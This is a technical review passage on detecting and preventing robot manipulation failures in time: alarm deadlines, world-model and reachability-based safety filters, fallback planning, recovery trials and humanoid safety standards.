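The right-hand side is the alarm's deadline, measured from the onset. Podolinsky and colleagues' criterion sets this deadline to zero, which is correct only if the time to harm equals the response time. If the time to harm is shorter, an alarm just before the onset is too late, and if it is longer, an alarm after the onset may still be in time.

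The table shows five invented runs on a robot that needs 0.5 s to respond.

| What happens | Alarm | Harm | Lead time | Alarm before onset? | Harm prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glass slips and breaks | 0.1 s before onset | 0.3 s after onset | 0.4 s | Yes | No |
| A plug jams and bends | 0.05 s before onset | 0.05 s after onset | 0.1 s | Yes | No |
| The arm drifts into a shelf | 0.4 s after onset | 1.0 s after onset | 0.6 s | No | Yes |
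| The robot carries a jug to the wrong place and pours | 1.0 s after onset | 3.0 s after onset | 2.0 s | No | Yes |
| The gripper crushes a box | None | 0.8 s after onset | — | No | No |

The monitor raises an alarm before the onset in two of the five failures and in time to prevent harm in two others, so it scores 40 percent on both measures. If the robot could respond in 0.3 s, it would also save the glass, and the share of harm prevented would rise to 60 percent. The share of failures detected before the onset would stay at 40 percent.

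A better measure is therefore the share of harmful runs in which the lead time is at least the response time:

share in time = (number of harmful runs with t₄ − t₁ ≥ R) / (number of all harmful runs)

Here t₁ is when the alarm sounds, t₄ is when harm occurs if nobody intervenes, and R is the response time. A run without an alarm counts as a miss. The measure includes runs in which the robot breaks something but still completes its task. It excludes failures that only waste time, which researchers can score separately by how much time an alarm saves.

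The response time should be the slowest value measured on the robot and fallback in use, at the speeds the policy commands. If stopping the arm doesn't prevent the harm, as with a sliding object, the deadline has to come from replayed runs like those of Shangguan and colleagues.

Stopping a random 10 percent of runs at the start would prevent 10 percent of harm, so the share of failures that a monitor flags in time has to be clearly higher than its false-alarm rate. Reporting that share at several false-alarm rates would let operators choose a threshold for their own robot.

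This measure requires enough recorded cases of harm, but no onset labels. To show with 90 percent confidence that a monitor raises the alarm in time for at least 95 percent of harmful failures, a laboratory would need to record 45 such failures with no late or missing alarms.

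## Experiments that forecast failure by predicting what happens next

A monitor has more time to prevent harm if it predicts the harm before the robot makes the movement that causes it. Some monitors are probes that check the policy's internal activity for early warnings. The probe built by Park and colleagues ran more than 2,000 times faster than a monitor based on a vision-language model. Other monitors use a separate network to predict how the planned movement will change the scene.

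### One cycle of a world-model monitor

A world model is a neural network that predicts future observations from the present scene and a planned action. The prediction is usually a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises what the cameras would see. One monitoring cycle has four steps:

1. An encoder turns the latest camera images into a latent state.
2. The world model predicts how the planned action chunk would change that state. Many models predict one action at a time and use each prediction as the starting point for the next.
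3. A smaller network scores the predicted states for signs of failure.
4. If the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot can discard the chunk before executing it.

Suppose an arm has gripped a full jug near the rim and the policy plans a fast swing to the left. The current image looks normal, but the predicted states may show the jug tilting. The method only works for events that follow from the scene and the plan, so it gives no warning that someone is about to bump into the arm.

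### Accuracy and timing in Foresight

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, built a monitor on V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model whose encoder learned from internet video. They kept the encoder fixed and used recorded robot runs to train the part that predicts the effects of actions. A small network scores the whole sequence of predictions since the start of the run. This history matters because an object on the table is normal before a grasp but suggests failure after the robot has tried to lift it. A version that scored each prediction separately reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.50 to 0.59 on real robots.

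The real-robot tests covered three tidying tasks on a small ReactorX-200 arm and one toy-collecting task on a Franka arm.

| Policy and arm | Runs | Actions per call | Calls per run | ROC-AUC, Foresight | ROC-AUC, best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, ReactorX | 120 | 100 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, ReactorX | 120 | about 85 | 14 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SmolVLA, ReactorX | 120 | about 85 | 14 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
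| GR00T N1.5, Franka | 44 | 45 | 38 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Foresight was the most accurate detector for three of the four policies, although its lead with GR00T was far smaller than the variation between data splits. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated household benchmark where successful runs averaged 8,557 steps, Foresight scored 0.76 and the best alternative scored 0.72. Gauge, a world-model detector that does not use the planned actions, scored 0.61. Foresight's use of those actions may explain part of its lead over Gauge, but it also trained on both successful and failed runs, while Gauge trained only on successful ones.

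None of these figures measures how early the alarms came. The ROC-AUC uses the highest score in each run, so a high score at the last call counts as much as one at the first. The published examples show alarms before the end of failed runs, but in one of them the robot dropped a book partway through, and the alarm could have come after the drop.

The training method also leaves the timing unclear. Zhang and colleagues treat every step of a failed run as a failure, as SAFE does, and give extra weight to early detection. The scoring network receives each step's position in the run, so on some tasks the length of a run could reveal its outcome.

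The scores are also far apart in time. With ACT, the monitor produced only 12 per run, or one every two seconds if the robot took 50 actions a second.

Each score took 184 ms on an H200, a graphics card for data centres, and the world model accounted for more than 99 percent of that time. The SAFE probes need less than 0.2 ms because the policy has already computed their input. Zhang and colleagues note that 184 ms is less than the time a robot takes to execute a 16-action chunk. The monitor can therefore keep up, but a robot that starts the chunk immediately has already been moving for 184 ms when the score arrives. They list this delay as a limitation for tasks that require fast reactions.

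### Horizon, computing time and response time

How much time a forecast gains depends on its horizon, which is how far ahead the world model predicts. If harm will occur at the very end of the horizon, the lead time is the horizon minus the computing time. But harm can also come sooner. With a horizon H, a computing time C and a new forecast every P milliseconds, the lead time lies between

H − P − C and H − C

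An event just beyond the reach of one forecast has to wait for the next, and by then it is P milliseconds closer. For a robot with response time R, a perfect forecast has H − R to raise the alarm once an event comes within the horizon. The earlier formula for the share of failures caught in time then becomes

(H − C − R) / P

again limited to between 0 and 1. The table applies this to two of Foresight's simulated set-ups and one invented case, all at 20 actions a second with a 184 ms computing time. The last column uses the longest stopping time of the Franka's first joint.

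| Set-up | Horizon | Time between forecasts | Lead time | In time if R = 150 ms | In time if R = 655 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: plans 10 actions, executes 5 | 500 ms | 250 ms | 66 to 316 ms | 66% | 0% |
| ManiSkill: plans 16, executes 16 | 800 ms | 800 ms | −184 to 616 ms | 58% | 0% |
| Invented: plans 30, executes 8 | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | 916 to 1,316 ms | 100% | 100% |

Of the two real set-ups, ManiSkill has the longer horizon but catches fewer events at the shorter response time. Each of its forecasts ends where the next one begins, so there is no warning of harm at the start of a chunk until that chunk is under way. To cover every moment, the horizon must be at least P + C + R.

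The robot could instead wait for the score before each chunk. A stationary arm doesn't have to brake, so even harm early in the chunk would be avoidable. But a 400 ms policy step would then take 584 ms.

A longer horizon has two drawbacks. In the invented case, the robot executes 8 of the 30 planned actions and then plans again, so most of the forecast covers movements it may never make. Prediction errors also build up. If each 50 ms prediction adds 1 mm of error and enlarges the existing error by 10 percent, the total is about 16 mm after 10 predictions and 164 mm after 30. With an error that large, the model may be unable to predict whether a cup will land on the table or beside it.

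Foresight's tests used one horizon per policy, so they do not show how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon grows.

### Computing the point of no return

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the states from which failure can no longer be avoided, whatever the robot does next. Most of this prediction happens before the robot starts work. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of an open bag of sweets. Just after an arm yanks up the closed end, the sweets are all still in the bag, but they will spill even if the arm then slows down.

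The method gives every state s a value V:

V(s) = min( m(s), max over a of V(s′) )

The margin m(s) is positive before the failure and negative once it has happened. s′ is the state that follows action a. V is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative while m is still positive, the failure hasn't happened yet but is inevitable.

Suppose an arm moves towards a shelf at 10 cm per time step, and braking takes 5 cm off that speed at each step. The margin is the distance to the shelf. When the arm brakes from full speed, it travels another 5 cm before it stops.

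| State | Margin m | Value V |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cm away, full speed | 12 cm | 7 cm |
| 2 cm away, full speed | 2 cm | −3 cm |

At 12 cm from the shelf, the arm can still stop with 7 cm to spare. If it continues for one more step, it will be 2 cm away and unable to avoid a collision.

At each step while the robot is running, a safety filter predicts the state that would follow the policy's next action and uses V to evaluate it. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot takes that action. Otherwise it takes the safest action available, which may be to tilt the bag back or lower it instead of stopping.

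The point where V reaches zero is the same kind of deadline that Shangguan and colleagues found for their tray by replaying runs with an emergency stop. V includes the time the robot needs to brake or recover but not the time needed to compute the prediction, so the threshold has to cover that delay. The filter needs to predict only one step ahead during the run because V already includes the longer-term consequences.

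### Latent safety filters in experiments

The exact calculation is only practical for simple systems, and nobody can easily write down the physics of a bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues therefore run the method inside a world model. A classifier trained on labelled images provides the margin, and a second network learns V from imagined runs, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets. To make the learning converge, they blend the formula with the current margin:

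V(s) = (1 − γ) m(s) + γ min( m(s), max over a of V(s′) )

where γ is slightly below 1.

In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed run, the classifier recognised the failure at step 28, after the red blocks had fallen. V turned negative 14 steps earlier, as the blocks began to tip. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 percent.

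For the test on a real robot, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on 1,300 runs of a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles, 150 of which ended in a spill. They then applied the filter to a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The filter reduced the number of runs with spills from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. A well-trained policy spilled a single sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

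These results measure prevented harm directly, which ROC-AUC does not. However, they come from few runs, and the test policy had one known fault that the training data covered well.

The filter checked the arm's movements 15 times a second, or once every 67 ms. That is fast enough for a bag that takes several check intervals to tip, but too slow for the first force peak of a collision. Computing power can also be a constraint. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a similar filter that helps a Unitree G1 humanoid robot avoid obstacles and runs on a graphics card outside the robot.

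A filter trained to prevent spills does not prevent toppling, and Nakamura and colleagues have to compute a new V for each added kind of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this with a filter that lets the user change the definition of failure while the robot is running.

Prediction error limits these filters too. In a simulated driving test, Nakamura and colleagues ended each imagined run after 25 steps, or 1.25 s, to keep the model from drifting too far from its training data. The recursion passes values back from state to state, so V can still reflect failures more than 1.25 s ahead, but it also passes back any error in the model.

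### Predictions in unfamiliar conditions

A world model learns from recorded runs, so it may predict worst in the conditions where a monitor is most needed. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by replaying a movement known to cause spills. The filter prevented the spill when they changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. Bags of M&M's are stiffer and contain sweets of different weights, and the filter failed to prevent spills of the classic and peanut varieties.

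With the classic M&M's, the filter intervened before the first sweet fell but too late to prevent the spill. A filter that intervenes only at the last safe moment has no spare time if the model's estimate of that moment is wrong. The image encoder probably recognised the new bag as a bag, while the model still predicted that it would move like the old one.

The model can also make errors that are harder to detect. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on a simulated car that never entered a certain danger zone. When they had the model predict the result of driving into the zone, it predicted that the car would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. A detector that only checks whether the predicted state looks familiar would miss this error.

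Their remedy is to treat uncertainty as a kind of failure. Several small networks each predict the next latent state from the current state and the planned action. If their disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the model probably has too little experience of that movement. The new margin is

m_new = min( m, κ × (ε − u) )

where κ is a positive constant. The margin turns negative when the model predicts a failure or when the networks disagree too much. The recursion for V stays the same, so the filter also steers away from states that would lead the robot into unknown territory. Seo and colleagues set ε from successful and failed runs of the kind used for training, with the same conformal method that other monitors use for their alarm thresholds.

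The uncertainty-aware filter was tested on a real Franka arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower. The training data contained 720 runs, including 90 in which the tower collapsed. In the test, the arm replayed 50 recorded movements that had each brought the tower down. The tower still collapsed in 82 percent of the replays with the older filter, compared with 8 percent with the uncertainty-aware filter.

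The drawback of the extra caution is easier to see in a simulation where a robot pulled the middle block from a stack of three. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Runs with a failure | Runs out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The uncertainty-aware filter overrode more than a third of the policy's actions. Even so, the robot completed the task safely in 72 percent of runs, compared with 58 percent without a filter.

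More varied data can reduce the need for this caution. In another driving simulation, the training data was mostly careful driving. With 50 random runs added, balanced accuracy was 84 percent for the older filter and 93 percent for the uncertainty-aware one. With 500 random runs, both reached 97 percent.

But the networks can all make the same wrong prediction, and Seo and colleagues warn that forecasts can be imprecise even in familiar situations. Their method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. If even the fallback action looks too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for help, which helps only where stopping is safe.

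Foresight's results show that detectors can also perform poorly on policies they weren't trained on. A detector trained on π0.5 runs reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on ACT runs, but one trained on ACT runs reached only 0.56 on π0.5 runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 often recovers from its mistakes, and that a detector trained without examples of recovery may misclassify it as failure.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

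Another way to deal with an unfamiliar scene is to leave time for a slower, better-informed judgement. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that does this for drones. A fast detector compares a description of the current scene with descriptions from earlier flights. If none is similar, a large language model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to use.

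During normal flight, the planner keeps at least one fallback, such as landing in a field, within reach. After an alarm, it plans a route to every fallback still available and requires these routes to all begin with the same movements. The shared part lasts as long as the language model may need to answer. The drone can follow this part without committing to any one fallback, and usually slows down as a result.

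In 500 simulated scenarios, Sinha and colleagues allowed the language model 1.5 s to answer and planned 4 s ahead. They counted how often the drone reached the fallback that the model had chosen.

| Planner | Fallback reached |
|---|---|
| Plans a fallback only after detecting danger | 15% |
| Keeps fallbacks available but ignores the model's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

They also prove that the drone will reach the chosen fallback within the planning horizon plus one time step. The proof assumes that the planner has an accurate model of the drone's motion, that at least one fallback is reachable at the start, and that the answer arrives in time. The planner avoids part of the world models' difficulty because it only has to predict the drone's own movement, which a burning landing pad does not change.

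The weak point is the assumption about how soon the answer arrives. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models for their hardware tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 s on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 s with step-by-step reasoning. Both exceed the 1.5 s allowed in the simulation. The simulated drone, which averaged 2.5 m/s, would cover 47 m in 18.9 s, so it would need much more free space or would have to hover. Newer models may answer sooner, but the time allowed has to cover the slowest answer.

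Skipping the reasoning saves time but makes the model miss more dangerous anomalies. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 recognised 89 percent of them when it reasoned step by step and 65 percent when it answered immediately. Being able to reach a fallback also doesn't help if the model chooses the wrong one or the fast detector never raises an alarm.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before an alarm occurs. During normal operation, it regularly queries a vision-language model for possible fallback locations, such as empty flat roofs, and stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot plans a path to a stored location, using a fast text comparison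 to avoid places that resemble any danger on the list.

On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version of this comparison had a balanced accuracy of 90 percent, while asking a reasoning model about each scene directly gave 85 to 87 percent. The fast comparison scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms, but it recognised only 82 percent of the hazards, compared with 95 and 100 percent for the two reasoning models. With two other text models, the comparison scored only 66 and 73 percent.

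The idea could apply to robot arms, although neither system was built for them. An arm carrying a glass could keep a clear patch of table within reach and slow down above it while a vision-language model decides whether to continue. At 0.25 m/s, a 1.5 s allowance requires 375 mm of clear path, or less if the arm slows down. The method would not help with a glass that is already slipping, because setting it down takes longer than the slip.

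## Live trials: what happens after an alarm

A fallback helps only if the robot can still carry it out after something has gone wrong. Live trials, many of them in simulation, test this by letting an alarm change the run in progress. The robot then stops, retreats, tries again or hands over control.

Live trials can measure both completed tasks and prevented harm. Suppose a gripper is about to hit the table beside the mushroom it should pick up. If the robot stops in time but then misses the mushroom again, the run counts as a failure in the success rate, even though stopping prevented harm.

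### Five trials compared

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera-based monitor on two real robot arms packing reels. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) had a simulated arm retrace its path after an alarm. The table compares these trials with three others.

| Trial | Robot and runs | When the monitor checks | Response | Success without it | Success with it |
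|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Simulated arm, 16 kitchen tasks | About 5 times a second | Halt, diagnose, then retry or replan | 6.6% | 14.7% |
| Landeg and Tambe, SmolVLA | Simulated arm, 2,500 runs | Once per action chunk | Pause and retrace the path | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| Landeg and Tambe, π0-FAST | Simulated arm, 2,500 runs | Once per action chunk | Pause and retrace the path | 85.3% | 92.4% |
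| Landeg and Tambe, π0.5 | Simulated arm, 2,500 runs | Once per action chunk | Pause and retrace the path | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Shen and colleagues | Simulated mobile arm, 200 scenes | Usually every 8 s of movement | Reword the instruction or take over briefly | 57.5% | 70.5% |
| Ajith and colleagues | Two real UR7e arms, 40 runs | 180–200 ms of computing per check | Predefined recovery movement | Not measured | 87.5% |
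| Podolinsky and colleagues | Simulated and real arm, example runs | Once per policy call | Pause, move the gripper, resume | Not measured | Not measured |

These success rates do not reveal how long after the failure onset each alarm came, or how long the robot then took to stop.

### Halting first, correcting later

In the RoboBRIDGE system of Yoon and colleagues, up to 200 ms may pass between a failure and the next check. If the Franka arm then takes its longest stopping time, the wait and the braking could together last about a second, not counting the check's computing time. That delay is acceptable after a missed grasp but too long when a glass is falling.

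The monitor's benefit depended on the language model that planned the task and diagnosed the failures. Monitoring raised the success rate from 6.6 to 14.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 but left it at 6.3 percent with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A halt alone does not complete a task, so a correct alarm may not raise the success rate if the diagnosis is weak. The halts may still have prevented collisions, which the success rate does not measure.

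Yoon and colleagues also show a real Franka arm halting after a mistake and then finishing its task, including in unfamiliar surroundings. They don't report how many attempts they made, so these examples show that the arm can recover, but not how often it does. In other cases, a mistake during contact changed the scene so much that further retries were futile.

The VLA-TuG demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues have the same limitation. In simulation, a robot was about to put a bowl into the wrong compartment of a dish drainer when the alarm paused the policy. A program moved the gripper towards the correct compartment, and the policy then finished the task. On the real robot, the gripper missed a mushroom and hit the table in a run without the monitor. In a later run with the monitor, a similar correction let the gripper pick up the mushroom. The two runs illustrate how one correction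 could both save a task and prevent a collision, but the researchers state that they did not evaluate the corrections systematically.

The probe also predicts the type of failure, which could help the robot choose a response. On real-robot tasks absent from its training data, its top prediction was only 8 percent more accurate than always predicting the most common type. A robot that relied on that prediction alone would often choose the wrong response.

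### Recoveries on two real arms

In the reel-packing trial, one arm pushed its gripper into a reel, lifted the reel and passed it to the other arm, which placed it in a box. The monitor, a vision-language model fine-tuned on labelled runs, received only the instruction and the camera images. The robot failed 18 times in 40 runs. The monitor detected 15 of these failures, and the robot recovered from 13. The robot completed 35 runs, and no false alarm triggered a recovery.

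Ajith and colleagues did not repeat the trial without recoveries, so nobody knows how many runs would have succeeded anyway. The recoveries can have saved at most 13 of the 35 completed runs. Because the trial was small, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 96 percent. At least 22 runs had no failure, and a monitor with a false-alarm rate of up to about 13 percent could plausibly produce no false alarms in that many runs.

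A run could still count as a success if the robot dropped a reel and then picked it up. This scoring is reasonable for a sturdy reel, but it would hide the damage if the robot dropped a glass.

### Retracing the path

Landeg and Tambe used a small network to estimate the probability that a run would fail. When the estimate exceeded a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the policy, the arm moved backwards along its recent path and the policy tried again. The program recorded the arm's actual movements because a table can block a commanded movement.

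The runs with and without backtracking had the same time limit. This matters because doubling the usual limit alone raised success by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. Backtracking then removed a further 19 to 48 percent of the failures on long tasks. Some of those runs were also used to choose the settings. Excluding those runs, the gain for π0.5 fell from 1.6 to 0.7 percentage points, while the other two policies gained about as much as before.

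The change in the success rate is

change = c × F − b × S

where F and S are the shares of runs that fail and succeed without the intervention, c is the share of failures it rescues, and b is the share of successes it spoils. On one set of short tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure. Spoiling 1 percent of the successes would therefore cost more runs than rescuing every failure could gain. The better the policy, the more selective its alarms have to be if the aim is only to complete more tasks.

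A retreat can also do damage. The program replays the gripper commands in reverse, so an arm that retreats past the point where it grasped an object opens its gripper and releases the object. This puts the object back where it was if the arm has returned to the right place, but the return is only approximate. A retreat also doesn't restore an object that the robot has knocked over. In a shared workspace, someone may have reached into the space behind the arm since it passed through, so a retreat needs the same collision protection as any other movement.

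### Why recovery is the bottleneck

The RoboHarness-Zero system of Shen and colleagues rescued 37 of the 85 scenes in which the policy failed alone, but failed in 11 of the 115 in which the policy succeeded alone. This raised the total number of successes from 115 to 141. In a control experiment that repeated the original instruction every eight seconds, without a supervising model, the robot succeeded in 17 of the 85 scenes and failed in 19 of the 115, for a total of 113 successes. The interventions therefore helped overall, but some scenes change outcome simply because the robot runs them again, so not every rescued scene is evidence of a good intervention.

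Of the 48 scenes that the policy solved neither alone nor with supervision, 46 had received an intervention, so a missing alarm was rarely the problem. Shen and colleagues also examined 80 runs supervised by a less capable model. In those runs, the robot recovered from only 11 of 35 failed attempts, 22 stayed unfinished, and two had unclear outcomes. In the main test, some corrective grasps missed and the program then kept the gripper closed, which prevented another attempt. In other cases, the supervising model moved the arm to a position from which the policy could not find its target.

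Waiting for the supervising model took up 87 percent of the running time. A simulator can pause during the wait, but liquid keeps pouring from a real jug. These results therefore show what the interventions could achieve if the task paused for each decision.

Shen and colleagues cite a study that reached a similar conclusion about another VLA, MemoryVLA. In *Predictable Before Action, Resistant to Correction*, Soddy, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) predicted MemoryVLA's failures early, but none of the four interventions they tried reliably improved success. An earlier alarm leaves more time to act, but the robot also needs an effective response.

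Handing control back to the same policy is often a poor response. In the LIBERO-Recover simulations, Liu and colleagues started policies from states produced by real policy failures. In the largest group of tasks, π0 succeeded in 39.4 percent of cases where it only had to repeat the failed action, but in none where it first had to clear away an obstacle the failure had created. Training on human demonstrations of recovery raised GR00T's overall success in this group from 13.3 to 20.6 percent.

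### Too late for the task, but not for the object

Whether an alarm is late depends on what the robot does next. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this by restoring simulated runs to earlier moments and trying two responses many times. In one, the policy continued. In the other, the robot followed a fixed script in which it paused, lowered and released any object it was holding, pulled back, and returned control to the policy.

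A moment counted as recoverable if the robot was likely to succeed at least half the time from there. Of 66 failed runs with one policy, 14 contained a recoverable moment if the policy continued, and 33 did if the robot used the script. The last recoverable moment came at a median of step 44 without the script and step 64 with it. A monitor that detected lack of progress raised its alarms at step 133 on average, which at 20 steps a second is more than three seconds after the later median.

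The script did not always help. In one test with a deliberately weakened policy, it lowered the number of failed runs with a recoverable moment from 51 to 41 out of 87. In the main tests, using the script after an alarm had a much smaller downside than resetting the whole run, but no monitor clearly did better than letting every run continue.

Preventing damage has a different deadline from completing the task. In runs where the robot later dropped the object, the policy's last chance to complete the task by continuing came a median of 34 steps before the drop, or 1.7 s at 20 steps a second. An alarm one second before the drop would be too late for the policy to recover by itself. The script could still put the object down safely, because it releases the object after 18 steps (0.9 s), but only if a surface lay just below. It lowers the arm for a fixed 0.3 s without checking the height, so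 from higher up it would drop the object.

### When a stop makes things worse

A robot needs a response other than stopping if the danger continues after the arm has stopped, or if the stop itself creates a danger. The table gives a fallback for common cases. The times for the cup, the jug and the legged robot are rough estimates from mechanics, and the others come from the grip and collision experiments described earlier.

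| Situation | Effect of a plain stop | Fallback | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A held object begins to slip | It keeps slipping | Tighten the grip | About 73 ms from slip to peak grip force |
| The arm carries a full cup | A wave can spill the contents | Brake gently, then set the cup down | 0.5 s to brake and about 0.5 s to lower and release |
| The robot is pouring | The tilted jug keeps pouring | Tilt the jug back | 0.5 s for 45 degrees at 90 degrees a second |
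| The arm has clamped a person | It may keep pressing | Back away or go limp | 50–75 ms after detection to back out, on a light robot |
| A legged robot is moving | It may fall over | Keep balancing, stop the arms, then crouch | Must begin before balance is lost |

If a robot arm is moving an 8 cm wide cup at 0.25 m/s, braking at 0.5 m/s² takes half a second and 6 cm, and the liquid rises by at most about 4 mm at the edge. A hard stop at 10 m/s² takes only 25 ms, but by the same simple model the liquid rises about 2 cm up the side. With a nearly full cup of hot coffee, the gentle stop is safer unless the arm is about to hit someone. In that case, the robot has to weigh the risk of a burn against that of a collision.

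The robot also needs a suitable place to set down a hot load. A pan that is safe in the gripper may burn a plastic worktop or a nearby person. The robot should therefore choose a clear, heat-resistant place before it lifts the pan, just as the drones in the previous section kept a landing place within reach.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends ranking fallbacks so that the robot first tries responses that don't need the failed parts. For example, a robot whose cameras have failed should put the pan down without relying on them, perhaps by following a stored path back to a place it has kept clear.

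Human takeover is another possible response to an alarm. *Physical AI* notes that it needs a defined transfer of control and a limit on the handover delay. If an operator needs two seconds to understand the scene and take the controls, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels half a metre in that time. The robot must therefore reach a safe state first and wait there. ThriftyDAgger, a method the survey describes, requests human help when a situation looks new or the policy is likely to fail. But its risk score estimates the chance of failing the task, so it may not request help during a run that completes the task and injures a person.

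### Robots that have to keep their balance

An ordinary arm on a fixed base can stay upright without power, but a humanoid robot needs constant small movements to keep its balance. If its joints go limp, its hips could fall 0.9 m to the ground in just over 0.4 s. If the joints lock instead, the robot tips like a pole. A uniform pole 1.7 m tall that starts at a lean of 5 degrees hits the ground after about 1.2 s. Either fall could injure a person nearby, even if the alarm was for a minor error such as a badly placed cup.

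The safer response is to keep the balance controller running, bring the arms to rest and then crouch or sit down. The robot has time for this only while it is still balanced. If a crouch took two seconds, the robot could not complete it during a 1.2 s fall. If the balance controller itself is at fault, the robot may only be able to soften the fall and steer it away from people.

Safety standards for these machines are still in preparation. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, dates its start to July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. As of June 2026, ISO listed the first part, ISO/CD 25785-1, as a committee draft, which experts still review and can change. The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay stable, whether they move on legs, on wheels or otherwise.

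According to DIN, the German standards institute, the planned European version of the standard excludes loads that can lead to dangerous situations, such as molten metal and acids. A factory that wanted a humanoid to carry acid would need a separate safety assessment, including a fallback that neither drops the container nor topples the robot.

Deployment of humanoid robots may well move faster than the standards for them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a Chinese draft plan to write those standards by 2028. In June 2026, the Chinese government launched a separate initiative to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that research on humanoids had been slow to adopt the key safety standards.

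### What deployment records would need to show

The five trials at the start of this section do not report the times of alarm, standstill and harm for the same failures, so their results cannot show how often a monitor prevents injury or damage in ordinary use. They also cannot show whether a robot caused harm because the detector was too slow, the brakes took too long or the fallback was wrong.

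Suppose an incident log recorded an alarm at 0 ms, contact with a person at 300 ms and a standstill at 450 ms. The robot was already responding when it hit the person. An alarm 150 ms earlier, or a stop that took 150 ms less, would have brought the arm to rest just in time. If the log contained only "alarm raised" and "person struck", without times, nobody could tell which came first. The times must also come from synchronised clocks, since an error of 100 ms between the camera and the robot controller could reverse the order of events less than 100 ms apart.

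Even complete incident reports would cover only the monitor's failures, because no time to harm can be recorded when a stop prevents the harm. To estimate how much harm a monitor prevents, researchers need to compare similar robots with and without it, or replay the stopped runs in simulation to see what would have happened without the stop. The tests with the Skittles bag came close to such a comparison, because they counted spills with and without the safety filter.

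Serious injuries are much rarer than spilled sweets, so a few dozen laboratory runs provide little evidence of how often they happen. To show with 95 percent confidence that injuries happen less than once in 10,000 operating hours, a robot fleet would have to run for a combined total of about 30,000 hours without one. A single robot working eight hours a day would need more than ten years. A fleet of 10,000 robots would need three hours, provided its operators recorded every injury and the robots did work in which injuries can happen.
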